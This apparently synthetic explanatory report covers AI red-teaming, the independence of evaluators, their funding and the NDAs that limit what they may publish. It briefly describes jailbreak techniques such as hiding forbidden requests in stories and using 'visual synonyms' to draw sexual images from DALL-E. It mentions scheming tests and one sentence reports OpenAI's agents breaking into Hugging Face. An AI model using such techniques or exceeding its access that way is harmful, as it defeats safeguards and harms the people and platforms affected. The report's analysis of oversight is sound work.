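# The independence of AI red teamers and the publication of their results

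## What is AI red-teaming, and who does it?

AI red-teaming is adversarial testing of an AI system. People, sometimes helped by other AI models, try to make the system fail, misbehave or cause harm so that its developer can fix the flaws before someone exploits them. A red teamer might pose as a fraudster and ask a chatbot for a convincing phishing email, or put a forbidden request inside an innocent-looking story. Since ChatGPT launched in 2022, red-teaming has become a normal step in developing generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video, and companies often cite it when they release a product.

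Most red teamers work for the developer or by arrangement with it. How much outsiders can rely on their findings depends partly on the red teamers' independence, which is how much they, rather than the developer, control the testing and what happens to the results.

### From war games to chatbots

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the name to the US military in the 1960s, when planners had a "red team" model the behaviour of the Soviet Union while a "blue team" represented the United States. The idea is much older. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024), an essay by four Microsoft researchers, repeats a comparison with the devil's advocate, the thirteenth-century church official who argued against candidates for sainthood.

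Computer security borrowed the term for people who attack an organisation's own systems with the methods of a real intruder. That trade has had decades to settle its customs. Two of them matter for independence: rules of engagement, which the parties agree on before the attack begins, and coordinated disclosure, under which the finder reports a flaw to those who can fix it and publishes it after an agreed delay. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, argue that AI red-teaming has taken over the name without these customs. They cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on computer-security red teams. None of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, the point at which the parties would normally agree on such rules. (The security papers had a gap of their own, since none of them described an attack on an AI component.)

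President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI defined red-teaming as organised testing that looks for an AI system's flaws and weak points, "often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers of AI". These flaws include harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and the potential for misuse. The word "often" allows for testers who work without the developer's agreement, but under this definition the developer normally agrees to the test and helps to run it. Feffer and colleagues objected at the time that the order did not settle who besides the developer should take part, what resources they should have, or how anyone should report the risks they find. Gillespie and colleagues note that the US government has since rescinded the order, including its requirement that developers of the riskiest models share the results of all their red-team safety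 tests.

AI red-teaming has no agreed definition. OpenAI's short statement *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) defines it as any structured search for the risks of a new system, whether by people or AI models, and does not require an adversary. At a December 2024 workshop on AI testing held by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, academics, officials and company staff generally agreed that red-teaming involves adversarial methods, though some in the field dispute even that (CSET, 2025). The participants also acknowledged that there were no established best practices for it.

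### What red-teaming is not

An evaluation is any structured test of an AI system's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards, and red-teaming is the adversarial kind. People use the word "red-teaming" loosely, which makes it easy to pass off one kind of test as another.

A capability evaluation measures what a system can do, for example whether it can find a flaw in a piece of software. The tester wants the system's best performance and may have no defences to defeat. CSET considers the boundary between capability evaluation and red-teaming particularly unclear, because people in the field often use the terms interchangeably. In expert probing, which is looser still, a specialist converses with a model and judges the answers. OpenAI's white paper on its use of outside testers, *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), gives the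 example of scientists who assessed how well the company's o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments. OpenAI counts this as red-teaming, although it is more like a subject teacher's exam than an attack.

An audit judges whether a system or company complies with a standard set beforehand. Feffer and colleagues cite an older warning from the military and security literature that red-teaming "is not an audit", and that people who treat it as one may share less about their weaknesses. An incident investigation begins after a system has done damage or exceeded its limits, and the investigator needs logs and witnesses more than a chance to attack the system.

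A red team can prove that a model has a weakness but not that it has none, and its findings apply only to the version it attacked, under the conditions of that test. CSET observes that people nevertheless tend to hear "we red-teamed this model" as an assurance that the model is safe. Outsiders learn very little from such a claim unless they know who the testers were, how long they had and what they could see.

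### The people who do it

The testers range from the developer's own staff to strangers whom it has never heard of.

In-house red teamers are employees who report to the company's managers and can often see unreleased versions of a model and talk to the people who trained it. Gillespie and colleagues point out that these employees have job security but may be unable to refuse an assignment, and may not be able to raise a concern in public without breaching company norms or a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids them to reveal confidential information. Inside knowledge can also limit their testing. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who do red-teaming or work closely with it. One said that testers who know how the developers trained a model lean towards the attacks that this knowledge suggests and become less inventive. Automated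 red-teaming, in which a language model generates the attacks, is usually done in-house too, since according to Feffer and colleagues it tends to require full access to the model's parameters, the numbers that make up the trained system.

Crowdworkers and data-labour contractors are further removed from the developer. The best-documented case is an early one, described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, recruited 324 people in the United States, 307 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 through Upwork, two online marketplaces for piecework and freelance jobs. The workers saw only a chat window. Anthropic assigned each of them to one of several models at random and did not say which. At every turn the worker received two replies and marked the more harmful one, and at the end of the conversation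 rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The workers reported their findings only through these choices and ratings. About 50 of them produced roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks. Gillespie and colleagues write that companies have since increasingly tried to move such work to outside vendors, often overseas, which makes it harder to trace who did it and under what terms.

Developers usually use "external red teamers" to mean experts they recruit individually. A developer invites a chemist, a lawyer or a speaker of a certain language, and receives the findings. The experts mostly get access through an API, which lets their own programs send requests to the model, though Feffer and colleagues found that they sometimes receive a version without its safety guardrails. OpenAI keeps a standing pool of these experts, the Red Teaming Network. It brought in more than 50 experts for GPT-4, which it released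 in March 2023. Gillespie and colleagues note that most came from cybersecurity or from trust and safety, the branch of the industry that polices online content.

Commercial firms sell red-teaming to clients, who choose the firm, give it access to the systems named in the contract, and receive the report. Some large developers use these firms more for their infrastructure than for their models. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a questionnaire the company filled in for an international reporting scheme, lists SpecterOps as a partner that simulates attacks on OpenAI's corporate, cloud and production environments. Smaller companies that cannot afford an internal team may hire specialist firms such as Mindgard or HiddenLayer to test their models.

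Nonprofit evaluators hire their own staff and develop their own tests. One example is METR, which studies how much AI systems can do on their own. Organizations like this, which are separate from the developer and able to review its safety claims, are often called third-party evaluators. The developer decides whether to give them access. OpenAI writes in its G7 report that METR tested o1 on tasks involving autonomy and AI research, and that Apollo, another independent laboratory, tested it for scheming, the covert pursuit of aims that the developer did not intend. The company says it reports such findings "where possible and relevant" in its system cards, the documents it publishes with each model to describe tests and risks, which leaves OpenAI to judge what is relevant.

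Government institutes answer to a state as well as to the developer whose model they test. In August 2024 OpenAI signed agreements with the AI Safety Institutes of the United States and the United Kingdom (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the AI Security Institute) for joint research, testing and evaluation. The agreements were voluntary, so the institutes had access because OpenAI chose to grant it. State involvement can be quite different elsewhere. One outside expert told Ren and colleagues that he tested a Chinese government body's chatbot using a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and monitoring firms. He wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat the terms, so the state had decided in advance almost everything he could find, even though he was an outsider.

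Public events let anyone take part in red-teaming. At DEF CON 2023, a hacker convention, more than 2,000 volunteers attacked several of the largest language models. They included security consultants and doctoral students, as well as novices and children with no programming knowledge. The organisers recruited the participants but had to negotiate with the companies for access to the models. According to Gillespie and colleagues, whether a finding led to a fix depended on the companies' goodwill.

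Uninvited researchers are academics, hobbyists and security specialists who test a product on their own initiative after its release, with the same access as any customer. They may report what they find to the developer, to fellow enthusiasts on a social network or to the press. Some developers welcome part of this work. OpenAI, for example, permits what it calls responsible red-teaming by good-faith researchers through its bug bounty, a programme that rewards people who report flaws. Outside such programmes, these researchers have no arrangement with the developer.

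Across these groups, people with more access to a system tend to have less freedom to publish what they find. Employees see the most but can say the least in public, while uninvited researchers can say almost anything about a system but have seen only what is visible from outside.

### How OpenAI runs a campaign

Ahmad and colleagues describe in unusual detail how a developer organises outside testers. They use the term "campaign" for one round of work on a particular model or risk.

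Red-teaming begins inside the company, where staff choose which risk areas to test based on early evaluation results, known problems with earlier models and the uses they expect. The stated reason for starting with staff is that they see the model first. For each area, they try to form a hypothesis about what the risk is, who might cause it and who might be harmed. In cybersecurity, for instance, they might ask whether the model changes the speed or cost of finding and exploiting a vulnerability. Outside testers can later narrow or widen these areas based on their expertise and findings.

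OpenAI then selects testers to fit the areas. It considers their profession, education, gender, age, location and languages. For GPT-4, the priorities included the natural sciences, cybersecurity and signs of power-seeking in the model. For the image generator DALL-E 3, they shifted towards misleading pictures and bias, which call for different testers.

The developer next decides which version of the model to give testers. It has several because it saves copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and adds safeguards as it goes. A version without safeguards shows the model's underlying capabilities, but it is awkward to use and differs from what the public will get. A version with partial safeguards lets testers see how well the model refuses. A version close to the final product gives the most accurate picture of the remaining risk, though it may still lack the monitoring and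 enforcement that come with release. Testing after release covers everything, but users already have the product by the time a problem is found. If testers had an early version, the developer may dismiss a finding by saying, sometimes correctly, that the problem no longer exists.

Testers receive the model with instructions that describe it "to the extent appropriate" and cover its existing safeguards, the priority areas for testing and how to record results. In exploratory work, testers may choose what to test, while in structured work they receive set topics and a threat model, which describes the attacker they are to imitate. The interface also influences how they test. An API lets a tester send thousands of automated prompts, whereas a chat window encourages conversation and a labelling tool leads people into narrow tasks.

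Testers report their findings in a prescribed form, which usually contains the prompt and the model's reply, the category of harm, a risk rating such as low, medium or high, and the tester's reasons for that rating. OpenAI's staff use these reports to decide whether an existing policy covers each example, whether the model violated it, and whether the company needs a new policy or different behaviour from the model. They turn the best material into automated tests, which the company can rerun on every later model with little extra work. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI took prompts from its red teamers, had GPT-4 write many more like them, and then used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether the system refused each request or made it harmless.

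In an OpenAI white paper, Ahmad and colleagues list "independent assessment" among the four purposes of external red teaming, because outside experts reduce "real or perceived conflicts of interest". The procedure they describe supports the more modest claim that outsiders bring knowledge the staff lack and have caught real faults. In one early case, red teamers got sexual images out of a DALL-E system with "visual synonyms", innocent descriptions of things that look like the forbidden content, and OpenAI strengthened its defences before release. But the company makes the decisions at every stage, from the opening list of risks to the final ruling on whether an example counts as a violation. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that testers and the company may disagree about what is acceptable, and their answer is "careful consideration" of the results. They also note that testers can have a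 conflict of interest, since many have research or business plans of their own. Early access to an unreleased model gives these testers an advantage over rivals, and so a reason to want another invitation.

### An example from 2024: GPT-4o

OpenAI followed this procedure with GPT-4o, a since-replaced model that could listen and speak as well as read and write. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), more than 100 external red teamers tested the model in four phases between early March and late June 2024. They came from 29 countries and together spoke 45 languages.

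| Phase | Testers | Version of the model | What it took in and gave out | Type of conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early checkpoints, still in development | Audio and text in; audio and text out | Single exchanges |
| 2 | 30 | Checkpoints with early safeguards | Audio, images and text in; audio and text out | Single and longer exchanges |
| 3 | 65 | Later checkpoints and release candidates, with improved safeguards | Audio, images and text in; audio, images and text out | Longer exchanges |
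| 4 | 65 | Final candidates, in the iPhone app | Audio and video in; audio out | Longer exchanges in real time |

The phases had 170 places in total, so some people probably took part in more than one. Only ten testers worked with the earliest versions, when there was the most time left to change the model. The larger groups joined once safeguards were in place. API testing was still under way when the company published the system card in August.

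OpenAI asked the testers to explore what the model could do, look for new risks and attack the safeguards, so a single assignment combined capability evaluation, expert probing and red-teaming proper. The topics included erotic and violent content, impersonation, copyright, identifying people from their voices, and emotional attachment to the model.

The most striking discovery was that the model, on rare occasions, imitated the voice of the person speaking to it. In a recording that OpenAI released, the model suddenly says "No!" and continues in a voice resembling the red teamer's. OpenAI responded by training the model on a few preset voices and adding a classifier, a second program that cuts off the output when the voice strays from them. It reported that the system caught 100% of meaningful deviations in its internal evaluations, and called the remaining risk minimal. The episode supports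 the method, because having varied people listen to the model revealed a problem that the standard text-based tests would have missed. The testers helped find the fault, but OpenAI designed the fix, measured it and judged the result.

### Recruitment, pressure and disturbing material

There is little research on red-teaming as a job. Gillespie and colleagues complain that companies give outside scholars little opportunity to study their teams and that much of what the public knows comes from promotional material. This makes the interviews by Ren and colleagues valuable, but the researchers recruited people through social networks and referrals in one country, and some of the most vivid findings come from a single interviewee.

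The 17 people they met were young and new to the work. Their average age was 26, more than half had less than a year's experience, and only two were women. Their teams were small and low in the hierarchy. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced a blue team of 17 senior engineers. Another red team was made up of four part-time interns.

Eleven participants said that red-teaming began only after the developers had built the software, in a few cases just before release. Any serious finding at that stage causes delay and expense, which affects how managers react. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise his boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. Another was testing weather-forecasting software when his team got into the system's back end and paused the sensors that fed it. The managers had at first enjoyed the team's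 fake disaster reports and considered using them as advertising, but they ordered the testers to stop once they understood what the attack implied. Managers in both cases tried to limit what the red team found without relying on a contract or threatening dismissal. Both men worked for outsourcing firms, so even testers who were formally external faced this pressure.

Red teamers have to get terrible material out of a model themselves, whereas content moderators, who remove abusive posts from social media, look at what other people have made. A red teamer may need to study a harasser or a trafficker, think up what such a person would ask for, coax it out of the model and then judge how bad the result is. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) call this "interactional labor" and argue that it is a workplace safety problem. They cite an earlier study by Zhang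 and colleagues in which red teamers described disturbed sleep, intrusive thoughts, constant alertness and moral injury, the distress from acting against one's conscience.

Red teaming can plausibly harm testers even when they know that no real person is hurt by their abuse of a chatbot. Pendse and colleagues point to a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated woman. They knew she was not real but still showed bodily signs of stress, which were weaker but measurable when she communicated only by text. The experiment is little evidence of how common or lasting the harm to red teamers is, and the direct evidence conflicts. Ganguli and colleagues reported that Anthropic's crowdworkers enjoyed the task and had no significant negative emotions. But those workers had received explicit warnings, chose their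 own topics and could stop after five short conversations, and they were answering questions from the company that paid them. A salaried tester who labels violent images all day is in a different position, so the conflicting reports may well both be accurate.

Most of the companies that Ren and colleagues heard about gave testers little support. Testers relied on one another, and one said that staff had to take responsibility for their own mental health. A woman at an e-commerce company said that her managers gradually moved the testing of pornographic output from men to women after male colleagues complained of its effect on their lives. This account comes mainly from her and may not be typical of the industry. Better-resourced organisers do offer help, and Ahmad and colleagues recommend mental health resources, fair compensation and informed consent. But testers may not use the help available,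 and Gillespie and colleagues criticise organisers who conclude that a red-teaming event was safe because nobody visited the therapist on call.

These conditions also affect how reliable the findings are. An intern on a short contract is in a weak position to insist that a product should not ship. A tester whose confidentiality terms forbid talking about the work also loses a common way of coping with it.

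### Six questions about independence

People in the field use "external", "third-party" and "independent" almost interchangeably, though they mean different things. "External" means only that the tester is not on the developer's staff. Independence is easier to judge when split into six questions.

1. Who selects the tester? A developer that issues the invitations can choose people for their skill, and can also decline to invite back those who proved troublesome.
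2. Who pays? The money may come from the developer, a government or a donor, and some testers work for nothing or for early access.
3. Who sets the scope? A tester with a list of banned words will find banned words. Scope includes time, since a short deadline pushes people towards the attacks that are easy to pull off.
4. Who grants access? This covers the version of the model, the safeguards around it and any information about how the company trained it. Access that the developer grants as a favour is access it can withdraw.
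5. Who decides the conclusions? The person who finds a fault may have no say in whether it counts as serious. The power to settle what a report concludes and emphasises is editorial control, and it differs from redaction, the removal of specific passages before publication.
6. Who controls publication? A tester may reach an honest and damning conclusion that nobody outside the company ever reads.

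In the campaigns that Ahmad and colleagues describe, OpenAI selects the testers, supplies the model, decides what the findings mean and chooses how much to disclose. The testers have some influence on the scope. METR picks its own staff and designs its own tasks, but needs the developer's consent to see a model before release. Volunteers at DEF CON had no obligations to the developers, but had only the access that the organisers had negotiated. Uninvited researchers need nobody's approval to begin or to publish, but they never see a model before its release, when a warning would come early enough to change it.

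## Who pays the red teamers, and does it affect what they report?

Developers support most AI red-teaming, either with money or by letting outsiders use their models for free. The main worry is that testers will go easy on a developer because they want its business again, rather than that the developer will buy a favourable report outright. For this reason, some evaluators refuse developers' money and rely on donations, which can create other ties.

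### Where the money comes from

In-house red teamers earn a salary from the company whose product they attack, and many also hold its shares. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that evaluators are likely to recruit some of their specialists from AI companies, and that these specialists usually cannot sell their shares for some time. A tester who leaves a developer for an independent organisation may therefore still lose money if a damaging report lowers the developer's value.

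Crowdworkers and individual experts are paid by the task or by the hour. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, asked developers whether they had commissioned tests from organisations with no financial ties to them. OpenAI said it had done so for its o3 model. It added that it had paid private consultants "in some instances", but that payment never depended on their findings. xAI had commissioned no outside tests before release. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, said it intended to share its model with independent organisations but preferred not to name them.

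In November 2025, OpenAI described its general policy on paying third-party evaluators in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*. It said that it offers all of them compensation, which some decline on principle. The others receive money, credits for using OpenAI's models, or both, and OpenAI said that no payment ever depends on the results. It did not name those who decline or say how much the others get. It also did not promise to disregard an evaluator's results when deciding whether to hire them again.

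Commercial testing firms depend on repeat business from developers. Vals AI, a start-up founded in 2024, tests how well models handle tasks in law, finance and programming, and also covers cybersecurity and biosecurity. Inc. Russia reports that developers pay for these tests, which Vals's co-founder Rayan Krishnan compares to a student paying the College Board to sit the SAT, the American university entrance exam. But the College Board has so many paying students that it loses little if one is unhappy with a score, whereas only a few companies build the most advanced models. Vals also has venture capital investors, who expect growth. That growth will have to come largely from selling more tests to developers unless other customers, such as the US federal agencies for which Vals recently started a programme, become a large part of the business.

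Nonprofit evaluators rely mostly on philanthropy. METR's list of supporters includes foundations, wealthy individuals and pooled charitable funds, but gives no amounts. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures what models can do, publishes the date and amount of every donation of $70,000 or more on its *Funders* page. Private evaluators also receive some public money. METR has support from the UK's AI Security Institute and earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office.

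The figures in the table come from METR, CNBC (2026), Inc. Russia, Epoch AI and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), an announcement by another nonprofit that researches AI safety.

| Organisation | Sum | What the sum is | Who provided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | $13.6 million | Contributions in 2024 | Donors |
| METR | About $71 million | Commitments over six months, announced in August 2026 | Donors |
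| FAR.AI | Over $30 million | Commitments made in 2025 | Several funders, including Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences |
| Epoch AI | $22.7 million | One grant, October 2026 | Coefficient Giving |
| Vals AI | $40 million | Investment round, August 2026 | Venture capital firms, led by Andreessen Horowitz |

The two METR figures are not directly comparable because the lower one, from a tax filing, covers a full year's contributions, while the higher one, from METR's *Updates*, counts pledges that donors may pay over several years. Evaluators have far more money than they did two years ago, but they are still much smaller than the companies they test. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC, and the leading developers employ thousands.

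### What refusing payment leaves open

METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it has turned down payment for particular pieces of work. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a contractor to help investigate. METR told CNBC that it took no payment for this. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR also evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement.

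METR's rules on donations have become stricter. In an earlier appeal for funds, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that the organisation was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". At that time, it was willing to take gifts from AI company employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses any donation made by employees of the leading AI companies or at their direction.

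METR still accepts free use of developers' models. Developers normally charge by the token, a fragment of text a few characters long, and METR uses what it calls "significant free tokens" for its evaluations, research and engineering. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes a report in which METR acknowledges that this free use, together with access to unreleased models, gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. If a developer withdrew the free tokens, METR could pay the normal price to test released models, and its new funding would help. But it cannot buy access to an unreleased model if the developer refuses.

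Critics have also asked where the donations come from. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and others have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives.

That reply does not cover investors. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor and listed Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt among the others. Tallinn is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences. METR lists both organisations as supporters. Moskovitz is the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, which funds FAR.AI and Epoch AI.

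These ties are a reason for disclosure, but they do not prove that any donor has influenced a report. It is also unclear which way any influence would push. A donor with a stake in Anthropic might prefer a reassuring report about Claude. But many of these donors give because they fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and they might find an alarming report more persuasive. Having many supporters makes METR less dependent on any one of them, but this offers less protection if they share the same outlook.

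### How a fee can bias a report without depending on it

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer pays an evaluator $100,000 to test a model, whatever the report concludes, and the evaluator hopes for ten more such jobs, worth $1 million in all. If a harsh report lowers the evaluator's chance of keeping the client from 90% to 60%, its expected income falls by $300,000, three times the fee.

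Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor who has written an unfavourable report might ask, "Is my business going to dry up?" Andrew Freedman heads Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for government-licensed evaluators. He told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on the large developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff".

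Being paid by the developer can bias a red teamer's report even if no one lies. A red teamer has to judge whether a flaw is serious, whether to spend two more days on a weak lead, and whether to put a finding in the summary or an appendix. Slightly favoring the developer in each of these judgments can change the whole report. Even if no evaluator did this, developers could keep rehiring the ones that happened to be more lenient, and the strict ones would gradually lose business.

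Developers have reason to hire strict testers, because a flaw costs less to fix before release than after it. OpenAI writes that criticism from outside reviewers changed how it tested gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and modify. But a company that welcomes harsh criticism in private may still not want it published. Evaluators are therefore probably under less pressure to be lenient when they report to the developer than when they publish.

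### Accenture and Faculty

The future business at stake can be much larger than the evaluation itself. On 18 September 2026 Anthropic announced that staff from Accenture, one of the world's largest consulting firms, would work as evaluators with roughly the same access as an employee. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the evaluators will red-team models, test safeguards and assess alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this work. Each company also expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in "building capacity in this area", which is a broader aim than the evaluations.

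Accenture already had other business with Anthropic. In March 2024 it announced a partnership with Anthropic and Amazon's cloud division to help clients adapt Anthropic's models to their own data (Accenture, 2024). Accenture and Anthropic set up a joint business group under a further agreement in December 2025, and Anthropic has promoted the partnership to financial firms, drug researchers and public agencies. Accenture is also a large customer. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that no other organisation uses Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on a larger scale. A report that made Claude look unsafe could therefore hurt Accenture's sales to its clients and cast doubt on its choice of software.

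More than 100 AI researchers, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter on the day of the announcement calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They said an evaluator should not belong to or answer to a leading AI company, should take no payment that depends on its findings, and "should not have other significant commercial business" with such companies. The signatories did not object to all payments from developers, so a fixed fee from Anthropic could meet their conditions, but the joint business group is much harder to reconcile with them.

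Anthropic's answer deals mainly with the fee. The company says the work is too urgent to wait, there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and in the long term the money should come "from pooled or government sources". It is also talking to METR and other nonprofits about trials those groups would fund themselves. The deal is not exclusive, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, so Anthropic can appoint other evaluators and Accenture can work for other developers. Anthropic presents Accenture's work with businesses as an advantage, saying the firm knows how companies use AI.

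None of this addresses the sales partnership. When NPR asked about it, Anthropic did not respond, and Accenture referred NPR to the two companies' press releases, where NPR found no mention of the potential conflict. Separating Faculty's evaluators from the consultants who promote Claude, and publishing how the separation works, would help. So would adding evaluators who have no similar business with Anthropic.

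### Evidence from other kinds of auditing

Auditing offers a precedent for this double relationship. Koivula and Tlaie recall that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, the American energy company whose accounts it audited. Andersen ignored signs of fraud, and Enron collapsed in 2001. Andersen was a large firm with many other clients and a reputation to protect, qualities that might seem to make Accenture safe. A single scandal cannot show how common such failures are, but an experiment in India measured what happens when the client no longer chooses or pays the auditor.

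The state of Gujarat required many polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid a private auditor, who measured its pollution and sent the results to the state regulator. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator on a two-year trial, which they described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They chose 233 of 473 factories by lottery and moved them to a new system. The other 240 carried on as before.

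The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of a price agreed with the factory.
- Independent technicians went back to a random sample of factories and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched those of the technicians.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully for the factories in the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from picking more honest people. Factories in the new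 system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations relative to those in the old one, a modest average drop that came mostly from the worst polluters.

The Gujarat study is strong evidence that auditors respond to how they are hired and paid, but it does not show how much AI evaluators slant their reports. The Gujarat auditors were submitting false readings on a huge scale, and nobody has shown anything similar in AI. The researchers also introduced several changes together, so the results cannot show how much of the improvement came from the central fee alone.

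### What could carry over to AI

The central fee would be the easiest part to copy. A fund or public body could pay evaluators a fixed fee for a set amount of work, and the developer would have no say in the arrangement.

Repeat measurements are also feasible, and in one respect simpler for AI than for chimney smoke, which changes from day to day. A developer can save a checkpoint and let another team run the same tests on it later. The model may still answer the same prompt differently each time, so the two teams would have to compare how often it fails over many attempts. The second team would also need the same access, which means twice as many outsiders handling an unreleased model.

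Paying for accuracy is much harder. A factory's emissions have a true value that a technician can measure and compare with a legal limit, but red-teaming has no equivalent. If one team finds a flaw that another missed, the second team may have been lenient, unlucky or less skilled. An organiser could plant known flaws in a test system and reward evaluators who report them, but this would mainly test whether they can find the kinds of flaws the organiser had thought of.

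Random assignment worked in Gujarat because many auditors could take the same standard measurements. AI evaluators are less interchangeable, since a team that can test whether a model could help someone make a virus may be unable to test whether the model deceives its supervisors.

The drop in pollution also depended on a regulator that received the reports and could punish factories. Most AI evaluators report to the developer, and a more truthful report may change nothing if the developer can ignore it.

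### Proposals to cut the tie

A pooled fund would take money from several developers and choose the evaluators itself. Developers have already pooled money on a small scale. In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined with philanthropists to create the AI Safety Fund with just over $10 million, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023). Mobile World Live's *Heavyweights eye bolstered AI security with safety fund* reports that an outside body, the Meridian Institute, was to hand out the money with advice from a committee that included representatives of AI companies. But this fund supports research into ways of testing models and does not appoint evaluators to check its sponsors' products.

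Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund to which each developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. In July 2025 they estimated that this would be between $10 million and $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, decide which evaluators qualify, and select and pay them. It would also move evaluators to a different company after a fixed period and give them a protected way to report interference. The suggested contributions now look small compared with Anthropic's planned investment alongside Accenture, which averages at least $200 million a year.

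A developer that dislikes the reports can stop contributing to a voluntary fund. A compulsory levy, which the state would collect like a tax, would prevent this. It would also make rival developers share the cost, so that a company that invited serious scrutiny would not pay more than one that avoided it. But a levy would do little for independence if each developer could still choose who received its share.

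All these schemes are limited by the shortage of qualified people. Freedman told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, and only some of them can test for any particular danger. If a fund has three qualified teams to choose from and two are busy, the third will get the job however good or strict it is. Moving evaluators between companies could also replace a team that knows a developer's systems well with one that has to learn them from the beginning.

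More money would only partly ease the shortage. Barnes wrote that the main limit on METR's work was finding excellent researchers and engineers, and that fundraising constrained recruitment "to some degree" because AI companies offer such high pay. A fund that paid competitive salaries over several years could train new people and attract others from the companies. But Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy that assesses the safety of critical systems, told NPR that anyone with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their career. A rule that excluded everyone with a past connection would leave hardly anyone to do the work. Requiring evaluators to sell their shares and keeping them off cases that involve close friends or recent employers would be more practical.

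The shortage of qualified teams affects random assignment most. A lottery makes little difference when only two teams can do the job, and the organisers would have to remove any team with a serious conflict of interest before the draw. Random assignment could start with routine tests that many firms can run and extend to specialised ones as more teams learn to do them. Some benefit would come sooner if a fund randomly chose the individual experts who review a report, since there are more qualified individuals than organisations.

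With public funding, red teamers don't have to rely on money from developers or private donors. Government institutes already employ their own testers, but they compete with everyone else for the same people, and a government that wants its AI industry to prosper may not welcome bad news about it. A government can employ fewer testers if it helps design the tests and lets a private firm run them. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* describes such an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute. The company argued that governments would otherwise have to build expensive testing facilities. However, the agreement let developers decide whether to be tested and whether the institute saw the results. Scale also made much of its money by preparing training data for AI developers, and in June 2025 Meta, itself an AI developer, bought 49% of the company.

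## What do contracts allow red teamers to publish?

Red teamers who see an unreleased model can usually publish their findings only if the developer approves. They agree to this in an NDA before they get access, whether or not the developer pays them. METR, for example, refuses payment, but it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under what it called a "standard NDA" (METR, 2026). OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report.

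Developers rarely publish these contracts, but in November 2025 OpenAI attached passages from its agreements to its statement on external testing.

### The terms OpenAI published

OpenAI printed three passages, which it described as "illustrative excerpts" from agreements with outsiders who test models before release. Other testers may have signed different terms, and clauses that OpenAI left out could change the effect of those it printed. The passages may also come from different contracts, since two call the tester the "Supplier" and protect "Confidential Information", while the third refers to a "Researcher" or "Receiving Party" and to "Proprietary Information". The first two also give testers different rights from the third, so this section discusses them separately, as the supplier terms and the researcher terms.

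An NDA usually protects what a company tells an outsider. The supplier terms also cover what the tester finds, because they make all of the tester's "Work Product" confidential. The excerpts do not define that term, but it would normally include the prompts the tester wrote, the model's replies, the scores and the final report.

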